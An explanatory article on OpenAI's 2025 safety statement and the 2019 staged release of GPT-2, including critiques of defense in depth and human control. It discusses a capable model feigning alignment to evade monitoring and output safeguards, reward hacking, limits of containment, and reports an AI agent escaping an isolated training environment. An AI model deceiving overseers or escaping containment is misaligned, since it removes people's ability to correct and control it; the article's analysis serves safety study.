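# OpenAI's 2025 statement that AGI will arrive gradually, and Miles Brundage's objection to its account of GPT-2

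## What did OpenAI say about AGI and safety in March 2025?

In March 2025 OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of the principles behind its safety work. The company said it no longer expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden jump, and it cited its reluctance to release the language model GPT-2 in 2019 as an example of the caution that went with its earlier view. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

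Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but there is no agreed definition. OpenAI's Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly adds a profit of at least $100 billion (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*). The lack of a precise definition makes it somewhat harder to identify a moment when a system becomes AGI.

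GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next and can therefore write text. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes weights as the numerical parameters that define how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without asking its developer. A developer can shut down an online service but cannot recall published weights.

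One danger is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Another is misalignment, in which the system itself behaves in ways that depart from the relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Alignment is the work of preventing such behaviour.

### From gradual progress to release

OpenAI contrasts two views of AI progress. On the discontinuous view, which the company says it used to hold, AI would pass suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers would then learn little from today's systems about the world-changing one, and experience with that one would come too late. They could prepare only by "practicing for the AGI moment", as OpenAI puts it, which means treating a weak system as though it were strong so that the right habits are in place when a strong one arrives.

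On the continuous view, which OpenAI now holds, the first AGI will be "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Developers can then make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Some of these lessons only emerge in use, because real users do things nobody thought of in the laboratory. So OpenAI adopted iterative deployment, releasing successive systems to real users and applying what it learns to the safety of the next. The company expects this to improve its understanding of safety and misuse, give society time to adapt, and spread the benefits of AI. It concludes that in a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The argument assumes that lessons from one system carry over to the next, which critics soon disputed.

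Although OpenAI described the path to AGI as continuous, it expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and thought the world afterwards would probably differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, illustrates this continuity by noting that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to be taken for a person, and daily life mostly went on as before.

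OpenAI's own example is the release of ChatGPT, which it called a "Rorschach test" for people in the field. It said their view of the release depended on how they expected AGI to arrive. Those who expected a sudden leap saw a setback for AGI safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

In a discontinuous world, OpenAI wrote, developers learn about safety by treating current systems with "outsized caution" relative to their apparent power. "This is the approach we took ..." it said, explaining that it "initially didn’t release the model due to concerns about malicious applications". The quoted wording is current and differs slightly from the original.

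OpenAI had made most of the general argument before 2025. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI also proposed there to deploy less powerful systems first and learn from them, so that developers would face fewer situations in which they get only one try.

In 2023, though, OpenAI treated gradualness largely as a goal. It wrote that a gradual transition to a world with AGI "is better than a sudden one", and it saw releasing one system after another as a way to bring that about. In the 2025 text it treated gradualness as a fact and based its case for releasing systems on it. The earlier text also includes a warning, absent from the later one, that an AGI able to speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly fast. OpenAI expected the transition to go "pretty quickly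 in the final stages" even if it started slowly. The company promised growing caution as its systems came closer to AGI, more of it "than many users would like". It also favoured independent audits before new releases and, at some point, an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows.

*Planning for AGI and beyond* shows that OpenAI held the continuous view by February 2023, so the change of view that the company described in 2025 had happened at least two years earlier. The 2023 text doesn't mention that OpenAI had ever thought otherwise. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) connects the turn towards wide release with the advance of AI that generates words and images, but doesn't give a year either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), went further back in *Our principles*, where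 he called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. His account gives a rough date for the start of that practice, but not for when OpenAI adopted the forecast it now offers as the reason for it.

### Three kinds of failure, five principles

OpenAI sorted the possible harms from AI into three categories. Human misuse covers uses of AI that violate laws and democratic values, such as censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda and scams, and uses that help malicious people do harm on a new scale. The feared "malicious applications" of GPT-2 belong in this category. Misaligned AI covers systems that take actions with bad side effects their users did not intend, influence people to do things they otherwise would not, or undermine human control. Societal disruption includes rising inequality and social tension, shifts in dominant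 values, and the danger that authoritarian states pull ahead of democratic ones by making better use of AGI. OpenAI said the damage could range from harm to one person to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

OpenAI groups its response under five principles. One of them, embracing uncertainty, means treating safety as an empirical science and learning from deployment as well as from theory. OpenAI builds evaluations (standardised tests for dangerous abilities), often starting from a specific threat, and runs them throughout training and deployment. It also says it will start work on risks before they have fully developed, for instance by testing models in secure environments with restricted capabilities. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, describes how the company tests models for severe risks before release. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance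 Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be distancing itself from mathematical proofs of safety. He found that strange because he thought it made sense to use every tool available.

The second principle is defense in depth, the third is methods that scale, and the fourth is human control. Methods that scale are safety techniques that improve as models become more capable. OpenAI cites AI-written critiques, which help people notice flaws in a model's work, and o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI used o1 to improve o1's own alignment. OpenAI hopes that increased intelligence will help to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but adds that this is "not yet proven".

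The last of the five principles is community effort. OpenAI acknowledges that no single organisation can make AGI safe, so it promises to publish safety research, fund outside work, share evaluations, support government expertise through the American and British AI safety institutes, and make voluntary commitments ahead of legislation.

### Defense in depth

Defense in depth means stacking several safeguards so that all of them must fail before harm occurs. OpenAI took the idea from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI developers were adopting the strategy across training, deployment and later monitoring.

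OpenAI applies some of its safety layers during training. It teaches its models to understand and keep to core safety values, follow users' instructions, handle conflicts between instructions from different sources, stay reliable when uncertain, and resist inputs designed to trick them. It adds other layers around the finished model: continuous monitoring after release, intelligence gathered from public sources, and information security. OpenAI tests the parts separately and the whole system end to end, and it brings in outsiders for red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find weaknesses.

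Layering is appealing because several mediocre safeguards can combine into a fairly good one. If each of three layers misses 10% of failures and the misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Independence here means that a failure that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If all three layers miss the same failures, 10% still get through, the same share as with one layer.

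Most real cases will fall in between. Suppose each layer has a miss rate of 10% when tested alone. If the second layer misses half of what the first missed, and the third misses 80% of what got past the first two, the share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. That is forty times the figure for independent layers. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this, which is a good reason for the end-to-end tests that OpenAI describes.

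In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argued that the layers would fail together when it mattered most. If safety training fails in a very capable model, he reasoned, the same abilities that let the model appear safe in testing will help it get around the safeguards on its outputs, the monitoring, and any later investigation. He thought that four extra layers might then provide one more chance at most, rather than four. He still wanted OpenAI to keep the principle. Against misuse, or a model that goes wrong in some odd but non-malicious way, he expected later layers to catch what earlier ones had missed quite often.

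*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), which cites OpenAI's post as an example of the approach, gives some support to the worry. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten will fail once in ten billion times. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. The paper then compares seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as a model that pretends to be aligned or a model that generalises dangerously from its training. The techniques that are easiest to add to current training shared almost all their weaknesses. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training.

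Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on reasoning about each technique, without measured failure rates, and it leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which they regard as promising additions precisely because they work differently. So it tells more against the layers that OpenAI builds in training than against those it puts around the finished model. (Mowshowitz's argument covers both.)

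One of their seven conditions is extreme or discontinuous growth in capability. For example, using the current model to supervise the next one may work when the steps in capability are small but fail if one step is large. Several of the other techniques have a similar weakness. On this analysis, some of the layers in OpenAI's defense in depth depend on its forecast of gradual progress, so they offer less protection if that forecast is wrong.

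### Human control

OpenAI uses "human control" to mean that people must be able to direct, supervise and shut down AI systems, including systems more capable than they are. Its measures start with a published policy, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI invites the public to comment on the Model Spec and trains models to reason about such rules. Because written rules cannot cover every human value, the company also wants models to understand the spirit of an instruction. A model that understands what people want should be less prone to reward hacking, which is earning a high score in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring.

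To help people supervise AI, OpenAI wants interfaces for inspecting, verifying and auditing what a system does. It is also exploring systems that detect their own uncertainty and consult a human supervisor. For AI that runs on personal devices or in networks of interacting agents, it proposes remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes. It wants people to be able to intervene and deactivate capabilities even when such systems can copy themselves, cooperate or change their own objectives.

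Mowshowitz approved of all these measures but doubted that they would keep people in control, because of competition. A human who must approve each step slows an AI system down, and once the human no longer improves the result, a firm that removes the approval step gains on competitors that keep it. Customers will want the restriction gone too. Authority passes to AI systems through many separate decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it. OpenAI's measures would let people intervene, but they do little to reduce the incentive to give up that ability. Authority can pass to AI systems this way without misuse or misalignment, so the process fits awkwardly into OpenAI's three categories, where Mowshowitz thought it deserved much more prominence.

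OpenAI has since conceded part of this. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported the company's argument that the rules must be shared, or cautious laboratories will fall behind. OpenAI had itself paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment, and said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or who would check compliance. It also addresses competition among AI developers, but Mowshowitz was at least as worried about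 everyone who uses AI, and a cap on capability would not stop a bank or a ministry from removing the step at which a person signs off.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* makes a different complaint. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligence, though the piece gives only its author's opinions. The author accepted monitoring, containment and fail-safes as common sense but objected that OpenAI had left out their limits, which its own people had once stated plainly. In 2015 Altman discussed keeping advanced AI development on computers cut off from any network and requiring human intervention at each round of self-improvement, but he was not optimistic that such measures would work against anything "except accidental errors". In 2023 OpenAI said that people would be unable to reliably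 supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

The complaint is stronger about containment than about supervision. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that supervision methods must improve as models become more intelligent, and that its hope of using AI to align superintelligence was unproven. A reader could infer that the problem was unsolved, though not that OpenAI had declared its own methods inadequate. The 2025 text has no comparable caveat about containment. Altman and Brockman conceded in OpenAI's November 2026 post that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

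### OpenAI's own reservations

In March 2025, OpenAI qualified its case by warning against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current ways of training will produce aligned systems without special effort. It wrote that what developers learn from earlier models is "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". This caveat bears on OpenAI's main argument, because iterative deployment is worth its risks as a safety measure only to the extent that such lessons carry over, and they carry over less the more the next system differs from the last.

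OpenAI also acknowledged that wide release might no longer be appropriate if a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits. It might then test the model in secure settings, deploy it in a constrained environment, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI said that before publishing weights, a developer should consider how a malicious party could modify the model, including by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. The company referred readers to its Preparedness Framework for its release criteria. The post itself does not specify a level of risk at which ordinary release would stop.

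OpenAI ended the document by saying that it might be wrong about how progress would unfold and asking to hear from people who disagreed. Mowshowitz thought the document was mostly very good and called on the other major laboratories to publish their own. Nolan reported that Brundage also praised most of it but objected to its account of GPT-2's history.

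## How was GPT-2 released in 2019?

OpenAI released GPT-2 one size at a time over nine months in 2019, but it did not describe the release as gradual at first. On 14 February, it announced the model and said it was not releasing it. By early November, anyone could download the full version.

### The model and its feared misuses

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes GPT-2 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI trained it on 40GB of text from 8 million web pages. The company found pages worth using by following links on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least a few points from other users. GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters and training data of its predecessor, GPT, but otherwise worked in much the same way.

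GPT-2 could continue a given opening in a matching style for a page or more. It also set records on several language tests without training on the tests' own material. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous best was 63.7%, and people score more than 92%. GPT-2 could also answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate, though much less well than specialised systems.

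GPT-2's text was often flawed. The model repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample. About half the attempts were reasonable on subjects common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical subjects.

OpenAI listed the misuses it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, so the worry was mainly that automation would make it cheaper and more common. GPT-2's unreliability offered limited protection, because a propagandist could throw away the bad samples. Fine-tuning also gave users more control. After further training on Amazon reviews,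 the model could write a review for a given star rating and type of product.

### From "not releasing" to staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text from it. It held back the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

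The February post contains no schedule of further releases. In the notes that accompanied the code before May, OpenAI hinted a little more at a larger release but did not promise one: "For now, we have only released a smaller (117M parameter) version."

The term "staged release" appears in an update that OpenAI added to the February post in May. The company defined it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with a pause after each stage so that people could study the model and the effects of releasing it. By then OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and it published them in this order:

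| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Early label | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117M | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 345M | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762M | 50% | First version of a report on the release, template for sharing agreements |
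| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5B | 100% | Updated report, stronger detector |

OpenAI initially miscounted the parameters, according to the notes in its *gpt-2* code repository, so older documents call the two smallest models 117M and 345M.

Observers described the May update differently. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that OpenAI had "revised its stance". Shevlane interpreted the update more gently in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation based on interviews with AI researchers, including OpenAI staff. He thought the February decision had looked like a "partial release" and that the May update clarified it.

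In August, OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change this. In November, it wrote that it had "continued with our original staged release plan". The public documents support that description from May onwards. For February, they show a refusal to release the full model, a promise to revisit the question, and a hint that the refusal might be temporary. Staff may have had stages in mind all along, but they had not published any by then.

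### What happened between releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's fullest account of the work. OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models before releasing them publicly. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Partners agreed not to share the model or use it commercially, and to show OpenAI their papers 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

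Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain tested whether larger models wrote more credible news. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray material such as advertisements, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

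The average was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI said the small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. That was a reasonable use of staged release, because the 774M model was already public and OpenAI had to judge how much more harm the full model could do. But the difference may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected a sample larger than 200 readers per model to confirm it. The full model's best stories also did better, with 19 readers giving perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774M model.

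An earlier Cornell study had compared human-selected GPT-2 samples with real journalism. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles. OpenAI said at the time that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of each ideology and wrote propaganda mostly consistent with it. The researchers then tested Grover, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that can write and detect fake news. Grover detected far less of the fine-tuned models' text than of GPT-2's ordinary output. But it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few detections among one group's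 posts would be grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI's own detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy in tests where half the samples were human and half were GPT-2's. It would be less useful where machine-written text is rare. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flags would be mistakes. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. In November it said the detector was not good enough to use alone and that platforms should combine it with human judgment and information about accounts and posting patterns.

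OpenAI also looked for signs of real misuse. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential attackers into three tiers: people with little skill or money, moderately skilled programmers who might build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for states. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage in February. This talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding.

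In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen discussion of spam and phishing but no code, documentation or actual cases. It added that it could not be aware of every threat. This caveat matters because Solaiman and colleagues thought well-funded groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and these groups were the hardest to observe. The researchers knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring also took place before OpenAI published the full model, so its results mostly concern the smaller versions.

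### Critics and replies

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote at the end of the year that many machine-learning researchers had seen the February announcement as an attempt to create hype. Many also thought it damaged the field's norms of openness and made OpenAI's results harder to check. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if they did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous.

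Howard (2019), writing from outside OpenAI, gave an early reply to the charge of hype in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*. He agreed that the model was mainly a larger version of an earlier one, but argued that showing what is possible is perhaps the most important step in developing a technology. His own warnings about language models, he said, had got little notice until OpenAI gave a demonstration. Shevlane points out that any laboratory that warns its model has a new and dangerous ability also claims credit for that ability, and university researchers already felt that companies took too much credit. The charge of hype is about OpenAI's motives, though, and GPT-2 could have been dangerous whatever those motives were.

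A more practical objection was that GPT-2 was easy to copy. Howard estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He thought withholding the model would give people at least a couple of months to prepare. Withholding it would also keep it from small organisations that might help build defences, while a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own. Howard did not know which course was better. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for something so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, similarly defended the release as a way to gain experience for later decisions.

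Other critics said that withholding GPT-2 hindered research on countermeasures to misuse. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate of Brown University, argued that it slowed this research more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own text. Grover's developers had made a similar argument. Solaiman and colleagues replied that releasing a model also enables misuse, and that the defences can fail.

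Their experiments partly undercut Cohen's argument. OpenAI built its best detector from RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, and it outperformed a detector built from a GPT-2 model of similar size. Researchers therefore needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples from all four sizes in May. But the most robust detector was trained on text made by nucleus sampling, a way of choosing each word from a varying number of likely candidates. The May samples included no such text, and outside researchers could not generate it at GPT-2's largest size without the full model. Cohen was right that withholding the model hampered research on detection, though probably by less than he suggested.

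### Two student replications

In June, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Google had given him free computing power, which he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI staff spoke to him about possible misuses but did not fully convince him. A researcher at MIRI then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that the field needed to get used to caution before it built far more dangerous systems. Leahy did not want to become famous for breaking a norm of caution at the outset, and he withheld the model.

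Leahy's copy was much weaker than GPT-2. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. In his *Addendum* (2019), Leahy reported a perplexity of 109.47 for his model on one standard test, against 8.63 for GPT-2. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, though he thought it might give someone a head start on a better copy. His decision is better evidence that OpenAI could persuade people to cooperate than that cooperation kept a dangerous model off the internet.

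Cohen and his fellow student Aaron Gokaslan published their copy in August, two days after OpenAI released the 774M model. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They put the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate. (By 2024, training a model of this class cost about $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*.) They stressed that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had done the work, and reasoned that because so many others could do the same, publishing their copy would help defenders more than attackers. They had adapted Grover's code, which its developers had made public while withholding their largest text generators.

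Hugging Face and AI21 Labs, which both develop language software, followed OpenAI's lead and declined to publish models larger than those it had released. In September, however, Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Shevlane estimates that the staged release delayed malicious actors' access to a model comparable to the full GPT-2 by roughly four to seven months. A senior member of OpenAI told him that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the full version in November.

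## Was Brundage right that OpenAI misdescribed the GPT-2 release?

Brundage was right on the main point. In 2019, OpenAI's staff said they were withholding GPT-2 because it could be misused and because they needed to prepare for stronger models, and they described AI progress as gradual. His claim that the release was fully consistent with how OpenAI deploys models now is weaker.

### The charge

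Brundage knew the release first-hand. He co-wrote the February 2019 announcement with six others, was the first-named author of the May update and co-wrote OpenAI's report on the release. He left the company in October 2024 after more than six years. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted to work with fewer constraints, complained of growing limits on what he could say in published research, and wrote of founding or joining an AI policy nonprofit. He was well placed to describe the release but not neutral, since he was defending his own work against a former employer he had already criticised.

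On 5 March 2025, Brundage wrote on X that he liked the "bulk" of OpenAI's new post but that it rewrote the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". Nolan quotes him as saying that GPT-2's launch "was 100% consistent and foreshadowed OpenAI's current philosophy of iterative ...". He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. None of this, he said, was "motivated by or premised on thinking of AGI as discontinuous". He also thought the passage shifted the burden of proof onto people who warn of danger, and said that if he still worked at OpenAI he would ask what it hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

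### Two versions of the passage

OpenAI reworded the disputed passage soon after publishing it. In the version Mowshowitz copied, the discontinuous view leads developers to treat current systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. OpenAI now writes that "safety lessons come from" treating such systems with "outsized caution", and that it "initially didn't release" the model. The new wording about caution was in place by 7 March, when Nolan quoted it.

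Adding "initially" fixed an inaccuracy, because OpenAI had published the full model by November 2019. OpenAI also replaced "disproportionate", which implies that the caution was excessive, with "outsized", which might only mean that there was a lot of it. In the new sentence, OpenAI at least allows that developers learned something from that caution. But in both versions OpenAI attributes its handling of GPT-2 to the discontinuous view, which is what Brundage denied. The remarks that Nolan quotes contain neither phrase, so they don't show which version Brundage had read.

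OpenAI gave no reason for the edit, so we don't know whether Brundage's complaint prompted it. The company also reworded sentences unrelated to GPT-2, such as its list of possible social harms, and may just have been tidying the text.

The passage makes three claims: that OpenAI held GPT-2 back for fear of misuse, that it was more cautious than the model's apparent power warranted, and that it was cautious because it expected AGI to arrive suddenly. These need to be tested separately, because evidence for one may not support the others.

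### Misuse as the reason

The claim about misuse is correct. OpenAI said near the start of its February 2019 announcement that it was not releasing the trained model because of concerns about "malicious applications". Brundage said the same that day in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview with three OpenAI staff members. He said that other researchers had withheld models and code before, but that OpenAI was the first to do so explicitly because of possible misuse and to announce it in a way meant to start a debate.

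Clark, the policy director, compared OpenAI to a lawnmower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by admitting its mower sometimes drips oil on the lawn. He knew journalists thought the risks of AI got too little coverage, and he hoped that giving them a concrete case would lead to a better discussion.

This reason does not depend on any forecast about AGI. Spam, impersonation and fake news require a cheap, fluent text generator and a person with bad intentions, and they would be just as worrying whether AGI arrived suddenly, gradually or never. If the discontinuous view influenced the decision, it must have done so through another reason.

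### Was the caution excessive?

GPT-2 did little visible harm. OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse by November 2019, and much stronger models soon followed. Clark, who later moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in a 2024 essay that Willison quotes. He still believed that well-founded forecasts of AI risks come true at some point, but admitted to "a poor record" of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policies.

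Nobody had that evidence in February 2019. In *Greg Brockman*, an April 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the previous model, from June 2018, "a good academic toy" with little potential for harm. OpenAI then ran much the same design at a far larger scale, and it suddenly began to write coherent prose. Staff drew up arguments for and against releasing it but could not tell which side was stronger, and Brockman said the decision "could have gone either way".

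Brockman argued that withholding the model was nevertheless correct because people disagreed about whether to release it. After the announcement, some told OpenAI that it should obviously have released the model, and others that it obviously should not have. He thought a developer should hold back when it isn't clear that a release will do good, so this disagreement almost by definition made caution the right choice. But people disagree about most important technologies, so his argument would justify withholding most of them, and withholding a model can also do harm, for example by slowing research on defences. A better argument is that wrongly withholding the model would have been much easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. If OpenAI withheld a harmless model, it could publish it a few months later, but if it published a harmful one, it could not take it back.

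Some outsiders favoured caution at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* based its case on the risk of fake news and astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. About 23% of Americans admitted sharing fake news, and a false story could spread without being convincing or even consistent, as long as it roughly repeated its headline. On this argument, GPT-2's lapses would not much hinder a propagandist. Others urged OpenAI to publish, and Nolan mentions an open letter arguing that the model's importance outweighed the risks.

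Mowshowitz writes that GPT-2 was a marked change in what AI could do, and that nobody understood what its effects might be. They turned out to be minor, but he argues that OpenAI could only find that out by testing: "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight." He worried that OpenAI would be badly prepared for later models if it concluded that it had been foolish, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

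OpenAI also appears to have tried to match its caution to what each model could do, whether or not it succeeded. In May 2019 it said it had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of GPT-2, how much human effort this took, how soon others might replicate the model, what misuse it had seen and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the 355M model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full version, so it published the 355M model and withheld the full version.

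Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a narrower criticism, about the publicity rather than the withholding. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual process but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of its own model, Grover.

Still, one of Brockman's remarks supports OpenAI's later description. He said the company could perhaps have waited until GPT-3 to take such a step, though he was glad it hadn't. OpenAI could hardly have waited if GPT-2's own dangers had plainly demanded the step, so some of the caution was meant for later models. In that limited sense "outsized" is fair, but "disproportionate" is harder to defend because the people who made the decision found it so close.

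### Did OpenAI expect a sudden jump?

OpenAI argued in 2025 that if AGI is going to arrive suddenly, developers can only prepare by practising on weaker systems. Even if that is true, a developer that expects models to become dangerous gradually also has reason to practise, because it can develop good habits early. Evidence that OpenAI treated GPT-2 as practice therefore doesn't show whether it expected AGI to arrive suddenly or gradually.

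In the release-day interview, Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement, expressed essentially the continuous view. He criticised the division of AI policy into short-term and long-term concerns, which he admitted he had helped to spread. He called it antiquated and attributed much of it to an overconfident belief that AI would matter little until it suddenly mattered enormously. Evidence was growing, he said, that "we're in a more sort of gradual world". He said this six years before he had any reason to defend himself on the point, but he wasn't explaining the GPT-2 decision and couldn't speak for everyone at the company. His criticism also implies that some people in the field did expect a sudden change.

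Brockman connected the decision to gradual progress much more explicitly. He said language models were "clearly on a trajectory" in which larger versions performed better, and OpenAI was going to make GPT-2 ten, a hundred and a thousand times larger without knowing what it would get. He imagined a distant successor, "GPT-20", with abilities that would clearly call for care. In his view, OpenAI had to choose a point between the toy model of 2018 and GPT-20 at which to start thinking about safety.

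Brockman called GPT-2 "a test case" for building a custom that AI research lacked, and he took computer security as his example. In that field, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company responsible and goes public if the company doesn't act in time. The security community took years to settle on this practice, and Brockman wanted AI researchers to start developing their own before they had a model that really needed it.

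His account does include a smaller jump. GPT-2's coherent prose surprised OpenAI, and Brockman expected more surprises from larger models. But this is different from the sudden leap to world-changing AI that OpenAI described in 2025. Models developed as a series can still improve unevenly, with occasional surprises.

Clark was also thinking about AGI. In August 2019 he told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building it, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. There were none, so OpenAI was creating its own. The company had made a similar connection in February, when it quoted its Charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It thought GPT-2 might represent "the early beginnings of such concerns", which it expected to grow over time. In its August update, OpenAI wrote that the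 issues with large models would "grow, rather than diminish". In all these statements, OpenAI was preparing for something more powerful and expected the problems to build up along the way.

The best support for OpenAI's version comes from elsewhere in Brockman's interview. He described the run-up to "the first AGI" as a distinct period, with a new age for humanity afterwards. He doubted that enlarging GPT-2 alone would produce full reasoning and thought the field might need "totally radical new ideas", in which case progress could jump when somebody found them. But he thought it equally possible that small changes to existing systems would be enough, and he didn't use the prospect of a jump to justify withholding GPT-2. Altman's 2015 remarks about supervising each round of an AI's self-improvement are perhaps closer to the discontinuous view, but he made them four years before GPT-2.

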